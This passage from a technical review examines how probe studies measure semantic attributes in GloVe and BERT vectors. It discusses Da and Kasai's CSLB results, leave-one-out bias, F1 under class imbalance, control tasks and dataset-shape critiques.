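Because the features are mostly scales, the probes were ridge regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the vector's entries and penalise large weights. Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted one for each combination of feature, model, layer and extraction method, using 4,000 words at a time and scoring on held-out words. The score is *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in a feature that the predictions account for. It falls below zero when the predictions are worse than guessing the average every time. They then refitted each probe with the feature's values shuffled among the words and subtracted:

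selectivity = *R*<sup>2</sup>(true values) − *R*<sup>2</sup>(shuffled values)

The shuffled scores ran from −0.58 to −0.01, so selectivity is always somewhat higher than the plain score.

Putting the word in a context, whether the template or real sentences, raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped for all 58 features. Real sentences did slightly better than the template, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies the extra computation in large studies. When the word was alone, selectivity peaked sharply and late in the network, but with context it stayed at 80–90% of its peak across much of the network. A researcher who used only isolated words could therefore conclude that a feature is readable in only a few layers when it is readable in almost all of them.

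The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. This is probably because the last layers prepare the model's prediction of a word, which can make other information harder for a linear probe to read. Features became most readable in largely the same order across models, with frequency peaking in early layers and pleasantness and concreteness in later ones.

For BERT-type models, the evidence against using late layers depends partly on the measure. The best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in only 7% of cases by selectivity, but in 30% by plain *R*<sup>2</sup>. The average loss from using those layers was modest, at 0.054 in selectivity and 0.027 in *R*<sup>2</sup>.

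### Reading only the last [CLS] vector

Tikhomirova and Wulff's results bear on Da and Kasai's only indirectly, because they probed for features of words, such as concreteness, rather than CSLB attributes, and did not read [CLS] or put attributes in the input. The closest evidence on CSLB comes from Li and colleagues, who scored every layer of BERT Large with the object in natural sentences. F1 rose from 42.8 at the first layer to 49.9 at the seventh, and the last layer was again slightly lower than the best, at 48.1. Their main comparison gave the last layer 45.9, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

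Whether to use [CLS] may matter more than which layer to use. Vulić and colleagues found that including [CLS] in a word's average consistently made the vector worse. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how well the angle between sentence vectors matched human judgments of similarity. The correlation was 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors, 0.55 for averaged BERT vectors and 0.29 for BERT's [CLS] vector without fine-tuning. A trained probe could still do well with such a vector, because it can give weight to the few useful numbers and ignore the rest, whereas the angle depends on all of them. But there is no reason to think BERT's knowledge of objects is easiest to read from [CLS].

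A low score from the last [CLS] vector is therefore weak evidence that BERT lacks the knowledge, since the attribute may be readable at an earlier layer or at the object's own token. If different kinds of meaning peak at different depths, as Tikhomirova and Wulff found, reading one fixed layer will also skew comparisons between attribute categories by favouring some over others. The losses that they and Li and colleagues measured are too small to explain a gap of thirty points, but they could account for a gap of three or four.

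## The attribute classifier and what it found in BERT

Once every object has a vector and a label, the rest of the method is ordinary statistics. Lucy and Gauthier developed the procedure in 2017 for static word vectors, and Da and Kasai applied nearly the same procedure to BERT in 2019. Some seemingly minor details affect how to interpret a score of, say, 80.

### Fitting the probe

The logistic regression for "is yellow" turns a vector **h** into a probability *p* through the score **w**·**h** + *b*. Its answer is "yes" when the score is positive, which puts *p* above one half. Training looks for the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

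−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*y<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *y<sub>i</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)] + (*λ*/2)‖**w**‖²

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label of object *i*, either 1 or 0. The sum measures how far the probabilities are from the labels. A canary, which is yellow, adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1. The last term is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant. Because of it, a large weight is worth having only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.

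The penalty matters because a probe on BERT Large has 1,025 parameters and fewer than 600 objects to learn from. With more parameters than examples, logistic regression can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. The penalty makes this harder, but a good score on the training objects would still mean very little.

Da and Kasai list a penalty coefficient of 1.0, the L-BFGS optimiser, 200 iterations and a stopping tolerance of 0.0001. They name no software, but these options match those of *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. It takes the inverse of the penalty coefficient *λ*, which is also 1.0 here. By default it gives every training object the same weight, so a few hundred objects that aren't yellow easily outweigh the handful that are.

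The effect of a fixed penalty coefficient depends on the input vectors. If every number in the vectors doubled, weights half as large would give the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. GloVe's and BERT's vectors differ in number of dimensions and probably in scale, so the penalty could account for some of the difference between their scores. Lucy and Gauthier largely avoided this problem by choosing *λ* separately for each attribute.

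### Leaving one object out

Both studies use leave-one-out testing, which makes the most of a small dataset. To test "is yellow" on the lemon, the researcher trains a probe on the other 596 objects and records its prediction for the lemon. The researcher repeats this for every object, so all 597 get a prediction from a probe trained without their label. If Da and Kasai kept the same 775 attributes as Lucy and Gauthier, they trained more than 460,000 probes for each kind of vector.

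This procedure needs several positive examples of each attribute. If only one object has an attribute, holding that object out leaves the probe with no positive examples to train on, so it is bound to misclassify the object. A CSLB attribute applies to fewer than four objects on average, which is why Lucy and Gauthier required at least five. Da and Kasai mention no minimum.

Lucy and Gauthier also used leave-one-out testing to choose *λ*. For each attribute they picked the value that maximised

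(1/*n*<sub>1</sub>) Σ<sub>with</sub> log *p*<sub>−*i*</sub> + (1/*n*<sub>0</sub>) Σ<sub>without</sub> log(1 − *p*<sub>−*i*</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the probability for object *i* from a probe trained without it. The first sum covers the *n*<sub>1</sub> objects that have the attribute, and the second the *n*<sub>0</sub> that lack it. Dividing each sum by its own count gives the five yellow objects the same total weight as the 592 that aren't yellow. In an unweighted sum, a penalty that pushed every answer towards "no" would look nearly ideal. Their paper does not make clear whether the final scores also come from left-out objects, though Da and Kasai describe it that way.

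Leave-one-out testing also introduces a bias. Suppose five of the 597 objects are yellow. When the left-out object is yellow, 4 of the remaining 596 are yellow (0.67%), and when it isn't, 5 of them are (0.84%). So yellow is slightly rarer in the probe's training data when the right answer is "yes". Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect using the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On random data this should be 0.5, but logistic regression with an L2 penalty averaged 0.23.

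Austin and colleagues also tested 49 real datasets. The median score was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out testing and 0.81 when they removed a second training example, with the opposite label, in each round. Scores that were already close to perfect barely changed, while those on harder tasks rose more. They did not measure F1, which depends on a fixed threshold, so the size of the effect on attribute probes is unknown. If the effect also occurs there, leave-one-out testing makes poorly captured attributes look somewhat worse than they are.

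### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is nearly useless for rare attributes. If 5 of 597 objects have an attribute, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99.2% of the time.

F1 avoids this because it leaves out the correct "no" answers. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a probe cannot get a high F1 by predicting "yes" for everything or only once. Both studies call this the fit score and use it to measure how well a set of vectors captures an attribute.

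Suppose a probe finds four of the five objects that have an attribute, but also labels one object that lacks it as positive. Four of its five positive predictions are correct, so its precision is 0.80. Its recall (the share of the five objects it found) is also 0.80, as is its F1.

| Probe's answers | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 99.2% | 0 |
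| The example | 4 | 1 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.80 |
| One further miss | 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| No misses | 5 | 0 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.91 |

One more miss lowers F1 by 13 points. If 50 objects had the attribute and the probe found 40 of them, with 10 false alarms, F1 would again be 0.80, but one more miss would lower it by only about one point. A fit score for a rare attribute is therefore rough, because a single wrong label can change it a lot.

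Da and Kasai chose F1 because, they write, dataset imbalance does not affect it. That is a mistake. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula that shows the dependence. If *t* is the share of positive objects that the probe finds, *f* is the share of negative objects on which it raises a false alarm, and *r* is the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, then

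F1 = 2*t* / (*t* + *f*/*r* + 1)

A probe with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01 has an F1 of 0.87 if 100 of the 597 objects have the attribute. If only five do, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.54, because there are about six false positives and only four true positives. Two categories can therefore have different medians simply because one contains more widely shared attributes.

Oneata and colleagues later subtracted the F1 expected from random guessing at each attribute's frequency. For an attribute that only five of 597 objects have, this removes less than one point, so it does little to correct for the fact that false positives lower F1 more on rare attributes.

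*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, criticizes F1 for ignoring correct negative answers. It recommends averaging the share of positives and the share of negatives that a classifier gets right. This measure would be too generous for rare attributes. A probe that found all five objects with an attribute but wrongly flagged 30 others would have a balanced accuracy of 97% and an F1 of 0.25. F1 is still a sensible choice for attribute probes, as long as readers don't make much of small differences between attributes of different frequency.

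### What static vectors captured

Lucy and Gauthier presented their study at a workshop on language for robots. They wanted to know whether vectors learned from text lack what people learn through their senses, as advocates of giving machines physical experience had argued. They first explored the McRae norms, where the vectors seemed to capture perceptual attributes less well than functional and taxonomic ones, and then tested whether the same pattern held in CSLB.

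They compared the median fit score of the functional and taxonomic attributes with that of the perceptual ones (visual and other), leaving out the encyclopedic attributes. They then computed a bootstrap confidence interval for the difference by drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference for each one. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results and shows how much the difference depends on which attributes happen to be in the dataset.

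| Vectors | Words of training text | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web crawl | 840 billion | 7.67 to 24.0 |
| Word2vec | 100 billion | 7.13 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 6 billion | −1.25 to 15.7 |

The prediction held for the first two sets of vectors. For the third, the interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance. In that set, functional attributes scored far below perceptual ones, so any advantage for the combined group came from the taxonomic attributes. In all three sets, the encyclopedic attributes had by far the lowest median. Text-based vectors seem to capture what kind of thing an object is much better than anything else about it. The evidence that they capture an object's uses better than its appearance depends on the training text.

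Scores varied widely within each category. With the web-crawl vectors, "is juicy" scored above 50 while "is chewy" scored below it, and "has whiskers" scored above 50 while "is triangular" scored below it. Many of the high-scoring visual attributes named parts, such as legs or an engine.

GloVe and word2vec mostly struggled with the same attributes. Their fit scores correlated at 0.83, although the two were trained with different algorithms on different text. Lucy and Gauthier offer two explanations but could not tell which was right. Learning from neighbouring words may systematically miss some attributes, or the labels for some attributes may be so incomplete that no vectors could match them.

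They also checked whether the low scores coincided with other problems. For each object, they compared its similarities to other objects in GloVe with those based on the CSLB attributes. The two sets of similarities tended to agree more for objects whose attributes were better captured, but the correlation was only 0.33. They then sorted the objects into 40 groups. A group of mostly foods, including bread, cheese and coffee, had a median fit of 61, compared with 82 for a group of books and menus. Scores within each group were similar, partly because the grouping method used the fit scores.

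### BERT's scores

Da and Kasai's probes for BERT took as input a vector for a whole sentence, such as "A lemon is yellow." The table gives the median fit score in each category, multiplied by 100.

| Attribute category | GloVe | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 46.2 | 83.3 | 37.1 |
| Other perceptual | 49.0 | 80.0 | 31.0 |
| Functional | 44.4 | 78.3 | 33.9 |
| Encyclopedic | 38.9 | 76.2 | 37.3 |
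| Taxonomic | 89.1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Overall | 46.1 | 82.7 | 36.6 |

BERT scores higher than GloVe in every category, and its overall median is nearly twice as high. With BERT, far fewer attributes score below 50, and many more reach 100. At least half of the taxonomic attributes have a perfect score, though the gain in that category is small, mainly because GloVe's scores were already high.

Part of the 36.6-point overall gain probably comes from BERT having the attribute in its input. Oneata and colleagues gave newer models only the object, and used a version of the McRae norms in which GPT-4o had filled in missing labels. GloVe scored 39.1 points above chance, DeBERTa v3 45.5 and Gemma 49.8. The two sets of scores are not on the same scale, but a lead of 6 to 11 points over GloVe is close to what Li and colleagues found for BERT on CSLB.

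Da and Kasai report especially large gains for physical attributes such as "made of wood", "does lock" and "has a top". More abstract ones gained less, and they name "is creepy" and "is strong" as attributes that BERT's vectors still failed to capture. They also list examples from each category:

| Attribute category | Perfect fit | Less than perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | has a barrel, has a bushy tail, has a clasp | is triangular, is upright, has two feet |
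| Other perceptual | has a sting, has soft flesh, is citrus | is chewy, is wet, has a strong smell |
| Functional | does chop, does drive | does breathe, does spin, does hang |
| Encyclopedic | does grow on trees, does live in rivers, does photosynthesize | is American, is hardy, is found in bible |
| Taxonomic | is a boat, is a cat, is a crustacean | is a toy, is a vessel, is an ingredient |

The right-hand column covers every score below 100, so it can include both a probe that made one mistake and one that failed completely. But Da and Kasai say BERT is "unable to fit" all these attributes. Five attributes on their longer list had scored below 50 with Lucy and Gauthier's GloVe vectors: being chewy, triangular, a home, a vessel or an ingredient. So some attributes that were hard to read from static vectors still had imperfect scores with BERT, though those scores may have been much higher.

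Da and Kasai explain the pattern by reporting bias. They think text often mentions growing on plants and driving but seldom mentions chewiness or strong smells. They admit that "is a toy" is a surprise, because toys are common in text, and suggest that BERT's training covers everyday events poorly.

Another possible explanation for these examples is that BERT's vectors group similar objects together. Many of the perfectly captured attributes belong to one kind of thing, as bushy tails do to certain mammals and photosynthesis does to plants, so this grouping alone could be enough for the probes to work. The low-scoring attributes apply to more varied objects. Triangular things have little else in common with each other, nor do wet things or toys, and a vessel can be a ship or a jug. On this explanation, the low scores have more to do with how varied an attribute's objects are than with how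 rarely people write about the attribute. A few hand-picked examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Are visual attributes the weak point?

Da and Kasai write in their introduction that contextual vectors still fail to encode some kinds of attributes, such as visual and perceptual ones. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a widely read survey of research on BERT, passed this claim on. It reports that BERT struggles with abstract attributes and with visual and perceptual ones that people are likely to assume without mentioning.

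The medians do not support the visual part of this claim. Visual attributes scored 83.3, second only to taxonomic ones and slightly above the overall median. Other perceptual attributes scored 80.0, functional ones 78.3, and encyclopedic ones 76.2, the lowest. The low encyclopedic score fits the survey's remark about abstract attributes, since Da and Kasai treat that category as the most abstract. The introduction's claim is closer to Lucy and Gauthier's finding for static vectors than to Da and Kasai's table.

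The claim could still be true in a weaker sense. A category can have a high median even if many of its attributes score poorly, and Da and Kasai do not show how scores are spread within each category. Shapes and textures may score poorly while parts such as barrels and tails raise the median. But that would be a claim about certain visual attributes, and it would need its own measurement.

The opposite conclusion, that encyclopedic attributes are BERT's weak point, is also uncertain. Their score is only seven points below that of the visual attributes, and Da and Kasai give no confidence intervals. Lucy and Gauthier's intervals were 13 to 17 points wide, although they compared larger groups of attributes. BERT's might be narrower, but a seven-point difference could easily be chance, even setting aside the doubtful category assignments and differences in how common the attributes are. The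 taxonomic attributes' lead over the next category is more convincing, at almost 17 points for BERT and about 40 in Da and Kasai's GloVe scores.

### The ConceptNet test

Da and Kasai also asked whether BERT's low scores reflect missing information or only the limits of logistic regression. They used ConceptNet, a large database, or knowledge graph, in which labelled relations such as "related to" and "antonym" link words and phrases.

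For each object and attribute, they looked for a relation between the two in ConceptNet, picking one at random if there were several. Each type of relation had its own short vector, which started out as random numbers. When they found a relation, they attached its vector to BERT's vector for the sentence and trained the probe on the combination.

| Input to the probe | Median fit score |
|---|---|
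| ConceptNet relation alone | 23.2 |
| GloVe | 46.1 |
| BERT | 82.7 |
| BERT and ConceptNet relation | 90.7 |

ConceptNet did badly alone because it has no entry for most pairs of object and attribute. Adding it to BERT still raised the score by eight points. A database with many gaps can help if it covers a pair that the probe missed. In the example with five objects, finding the one missed object would raise F1 from 0.80 to 0.91.

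Da and Kasai conclude that BERT "simply lacks the features" and that the classifier's capacity is not the problem. They reason that more input would not have helped a classifier already at the limit of its capacity. It did help, so the classifier must have lacked information.

This does not follow, because the new input was much easier to use than the old. Suppose that two of the numbers in BERT's vector, *u* and *v*, are always 1 or −1, and that an object is yellow exactly when they are equal. The vector then contains enough to identify yellow objects. But a linear probe computes the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*u* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v* + *b*, which would have to be positive for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Those two scores add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The score would also have to be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which again add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative, and no weights can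 satisfy both conditions.

Suppose BERT's vector is extended with a number that is 1 when ConceptNet links the object to *yellow* and 0 otherwise. The probe can put a large weight on this number and score higher, even if BERT's vector already contained the information. An eight-point gain could therefore mean either that BERT lacked the information or that the probe couldn't extract it.

The ConceptNet relation is also evidence about a specific pair, so looking up *lemon* and *yellow* comes close to looking up the answer. The scores would also have risen if Da and Kasai had attached the correct CSLB labels to a random half of the pairs, but that increase would not be evidence about BERT. Some of ConceptNet's entries also come from volunteers who typed in facts that occurred to them, much as the CSLB participants did. A relation may therefore help predict which true attributes people list,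 as well as which attributes are true.

The test shows that a median higher than BERT's 82.7 is possible with these labels and this kind of probe. Missing labels and the small number of positive examples lower the scores, but they don't by themselves explain why BERT's median was no higher.

Da and Kasai also tried other classifiers and found no significant difference. They name only an "SVD" classifier, presumably a slip for SVM (support vector machine). An SVM can use a straight boundary, like logistic regression, or a curved one, and they don't specify which they used. With a straight boundary, it would have failed on the example above for the same reason.

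Other studies give some reason to suspect that linear probes miss information. Oneata and colleagues point out that Sommerauer and Fokkens got better scores from small neural networks, which can use combinations of numbers, than from logistic regression. Rogers and colleagues warn that a probe may fail to detect a pattern that is present, but also that a more complex probe may itself add knowledge.

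The test would be more informative if it gave the probe only the object, since the graph could then not supply the answer for a particular pair. Oneata and colleagues' comparison includes a similar test. Numberbatch, a set of static vectors that combines ConceptNet with GloVe and word2vec, scored 44.1 above chance, five points more than GloVe alone. This suggests that the graph adds information about objects, or at least makes it easier to extract, although word2vec may account for some of the gain. But Gemma scored 49.8 without a knowledge graph, so much of what static vectors lack can be learned from text.

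## What a probe score can and cannot show

When a probe for "has a beak" scores 90, BERT's vectors must contain something that correlates with having a beak, but not necessarily knowledge about beaks. The probe may have memorised its training examples, or it may only be detecting birds. The makeup of the dataset can also raise or lower a score. A low score does not necessarily mean that the vectors lack the information, and BERT may not use an attribute in its own predictions even if a probe can predict it perfectly.

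### Memorised answers

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its correct answers may come from the labels rather than the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using part-of-speech tagging. Their probes read vectors from the contextual model ELMo and chose one of 45 tags for each word in a sentence. They also created a control task that used the same tags but assigned one at random to each word in the vocabulary. If *lemon* was assigned the preposition tag, for example, every *lemon* in the data counted as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

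| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it learns the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word a vector belongs to in the first layer, and that the probe uses this information.

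*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, objects that the best way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike language. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorise each word needs a longer message, even if its final accuracy is high.

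Memorisation is a much smaller danger for attribute probes. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words it saw in training. In leave-one-out testing, the probe that classifies the lemon has not been trained on it, so a probe trained on random labels would score at chance. Da and Kasai report no control task, but this matters little because of how they tested. It would matter if they had used several sentences per object and split the lemon sentences between the training and test data.

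### Recognising birds

Leave-one-out testing does not rule out another shortcut, in which the probe detects an object's category instead of the attribute. Nearly everything with a beak is a bird, so a probe for beaks that has learned only to detect birds will be right about almost every object. Leaving out the robin does not prevent this, because the other birds remain in the training data and their vectors resemble the robin's.

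Sommerauer and Fokkens tried to separate attributes from this general similarity in word2vec vectors. They compared two classifiers, logistic regression and a small neural network, with a cruder method that averages the vectors of objects known to have an attribute and assigns the attribute to the words closest to that average. For the cruder method, they tried cut-offs from 100 to 1,000 words and kept the best one for each attribute. They reasoned that all the methods should do well if an attribute simply follows similarity. If only the classifiers do well, the vectors probably encode the attribute itself, and if every method fails, the vectors probably don't encode it.

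Their results on the original CSLB labels show a weakness in this reasoning. For "has a beak", the nearest-neighbour method had an F1 of 0.63 and logistic regression 0.83, which would suggest that the vectors encode beaks. But the gap is almost the same for "is a mammal", 0.69 against 0.85, and being a mammal is only membership of a class. Classifiers are better at identifying which items belong to a class, partly because they learn from negative examples, which the nearest-neighbour method ignores. A gap between the methods therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut.

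A probe score is more informative when the negative examples are harder to tell from the positive ones. Sommerauer and Fokkens first derived some negatives by logic, for example that food does not have wheels. The negatives for "has wheels" were then mostly food, animals and plants, which a probe can separate from vehicles without using any information about wheels. They therefore asked crowd workers about harder cases, including objects that a method had wrongly marked as positive and words close to the true positives, such as the neighbours of *sledge* and *ship*. The workers could answer "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". Sommerauer and Fokkens left out the "possibly" cases and checked disagreements by hand.

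The table gives F1 on the cleaned data. The "always yes" column shows the F1 of a probe that labels every object as having the attribute. This score depends only on how many objects have the attribute and how many don't.

| Attribute | With / without | Always "yes" | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
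| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens conclude, with many caveats, that word vectors capture attributes that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not perceptual ones such as colour. The contrast is weaker than the raw scores suggest. Under logistic regression, "is dangerous" and "is yellow" score 41 points apart, but labelling every object positive already gives a gap of 36 points, because the two attributes have different proportions of positive examples. From that baseline, logistic regression covers about half the distance to a perfect score for "is dangerous"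 and only a tenth for "is yellow", so some contrast remains. With the neural network, however, the figure for "is yellow" rises to about two fifths. The researchers did not expect the high scores for "made of wood" and "is black", and they attribute them to the class shortcut, since many of the objects not made of wood were animals and food, and many of the black things were animals.

Individual predictions are more persuasive. On a subset containing only crowd-checked examples, the classifiers still scored 0.86 for "is dangerous", while the objects that the nearest-neighbour method labelled dangerous were mostly weapons and included no animals. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra, although all three are large African plant-eaters. They also labelled cocaine dangerous, and the neural network labelled an imitation pistol not dangerous. A probe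 that used only the broad class of each object could not do this. These cases are hand-picked, though, so they don't show how often the classifiers made such distinctions.

A control task designed around the shortcut could measure it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for an unrelated kind of probe, whose labels partly depend on how far a model has got in its reasoning. The control shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position in the reasoning. A probe that used only the position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the study's probes did better on the real ones.

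For attributes, a researcher could shuffle the "is dangerous" labels within each class, such as animals or tools, so that every class keeps its number of dangerous members. This would lower the score of a probe that distinguishes rhinos from zebras, but not of one that recognises only classes. Shuffling "has a beak" among the birds would change almost nothing, because nearly all of them have one. Selectivity would be close to zero, which is the right result, since such data cannot separate knowledge of beaks from knowledge of birds.

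Recognising the object is sometimes a legitimate way to infer its attributes. People know that a lemon in a black-and-white photograph is yellow because they know it is a lemon. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether image models encode these usual colours. They turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes to choose among ten colours. They held out all pictures of an object together, so a probe tested on bananas had to rely on what grey bananas share with other yellow things. The largest model in one family reached 48%, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

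One check of this result used images from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which recolours objects in unlikely ways. After the images were converted to grey, probes could still find a strawberry's usual colour but not the false colour it had been given. A second probe identified the object in each picture. In the later layers of four of the five models, the colour probe's answer matched that object's usual colour in about 55–65% of cases, so colour was often, but far from always, tied to the object's identity.

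### The shape of the dataset

Herasimchyk and colleagues make the broadest criticism of attribute prediction. They replaced the attributes with nonsense ones, some of which scored almost as well as the real attributes.

They trained a single mapping to predict all the attributes at once, rather than one probe per attribute. Its input was each word's vector from layer 0 of the smaller BERT, before the model mixes in any context. For the McRae norms, the mapping compressed BERT's 768 numbers into 25 and used those to score 2,526 attributes. They took the ten highest-scoring attributes for each held-out object as the prediction and used F1 to measure the overlap with the attributes that people listed. They did the same with the Buchanan norms, a crowdsourced set of 4,436 words. For Binder's ratings, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual values on 62 dimensions.

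| What the mapping predicts | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attributes, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real attributes, from those same attributes | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random attributes, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random attributes, from those same attributes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Real attributes with scrambled taxonomic ones, from BERT | 0.23 | – | – |
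| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the mapping receives an object's complete list of McRae attributes and only has to reproduce it, yet F1 is just 0.27. BERT's 0.25 is therefore nearly as good as this method allows, and it isn't evidence that BERT lacks three quarters of the attributes.

The low ceiling has several causes. About 67% of the McRae attributes belong to a single object, so when that object is held out, the mapping has no example to learn from. But these attributes make up only about 23% of the object-attribute pairs. The limit of ten guesses also lowers the ceiling, but it would still allow an F1 of about 0.85 for an object with the average 13.4 attributes. Much of the loss probably occurs because the mapping has to predict 2,526 attributes from 25 numbers. Using more numbers would not have solved this, because the mapping overfits.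 With 300, F1 rose to 0.79 on the training objects but stayed at 0.24 on held-out objects.

The score of 0.10 for random attributes is surprisingly high, since nothing in BERT's vector for *lemon* can help predict attributes assigned at random. If every attribute were equally likely to be drawn, blind guessing would give an F1 below 0.01. Most likely, the draw preserved how common each attribute was, so the mapping could score 0.10 by predicting the same common attributes for every object.

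The taxonomic test replaced each object's categories with false ones. The raven, for instance, might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Herasimchyk and colleagues find this surprising, because other research has shown that word vectors reflect categories well. But their measure understates the damage, because the raven's other attributes remained correct, and when "is an animal" drops out of the top ten, another true attribute can take its place. The score also had little room to fall, since an F1 of 0.25 corresponds to about three correct guesses out of ten.

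The researchers replaced each rating on Binder's dimensions with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension. For *lemon*, the value is 0 for "taste" and 6 for "temperature". BERT's vectors predicted these values with a correlation of 0.71, close to the 0.74 for the real ratings. The researchers attributed this to the many ties. Another likely reason is that the order of the dimensions hardly changes from word to word, since "temperature" is always longer than "taste". If the correlation compares the dimensions within each word, a mapping could score well by predicting the same average values for every word. The correlation for the real ratings may be high partly for the same reason.

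Finally, Herasimchyk and colleagues checked how many of an object's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also among the ten nearest to its predicted attributes. On Binder, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the word lengths 0.30, so success at predicting word lengths could no longer be mistaken for knowledge. On McRae, the real attributes scored 0.37 and random ones 0.19. They conclude that such mappings recover which objects resemble each other, but not the individual attributes behind the resemblance. A mapping can place the raven next to the crow, and so predict that it is black and flies, without containing anything specific to blackness or flight.

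### How much of this applies to Da and Kasai

Several of these problems come from the joint mapping and disappear with one probe per attribute. A probe for "is yellow" has no bottleneck of 25 numbers, and "is yellow" doesn't compete with other attributes for ten places. Guessing common attributes for every object doesn't raise the score either, because the probe's F1 depends on telling yellow objects from the rest. With scrambled labels, a probe for "is an animal" would score at about chance.

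Attributes that belong to only one object always score zero in leave-one-out testing, and Da and Kasai almost certainly left most of them out. If these attributes had been as common as they are in the McRae norms, BERT's median score would have been zero instead of 82.7.

Layer 0 is also a poor choice for probing what information BERT encodes. Oneata and colleagues probed Gemma and got an F1 score 32.8 points above chance from layer 0 with the word on its own, and 44.9 points above chance from the last layer with the word in sentences.

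A separate probe, like a joint mapping, can use an object's resemblance to other objects. Oneata and colleagues found that probes do better on attributes whose objects mostly belong to one class. The warning about comparing datasets also applies to comparing attribute categories, because a difference in their scores may only reflect how closely their attributes follow object classes.

It would take a new experiment to tell how far similarity explains Da and Kasai's scores, because their vectors come from sentences that mention the attribute, such as "A robin has a beak." One simple test would be to train the beak probe on sentences that mention a different attribute, such as "A robin is yellow." If the probe still scored as well, the mention of a beak would be irrelevant, and the probe would be relying on what BERT encodes about the robin in general. If the score fell, the difference would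 come from BERT processing the object together with the attribute. Shuffling labels within each class would then show whether the probe distinguishes between objects of the same class.

### Why a low score may mean little

With few positive examples, a probe can fail even when its input contains the answer. Suppose that the only input is a number that is 1 for yellow objects and 0 for all others. Five of the 597 objects are yellow, and the probe has Da and Kasai's penalty coefficient of 1.0. When one of the yellow objects is left out, training minimises

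4 log(1 + e<sup>−(*w* + *b*)</sup>) + 592 log(1 + e<sup>*b*</sup>) + *w*²/2

The first term covers the four remaining yellow objects, the second covers the 592 others, and the third is the penalty. The minimum is at about *w* = 3.40 and *b* = −5.15, which gives the left-out object a probability of 0.15 of being yellow, so the probe classifies it as not yellow. The same happens with each of the other yellow objects, so the probe's F1 is zero even though the clue is perfect.

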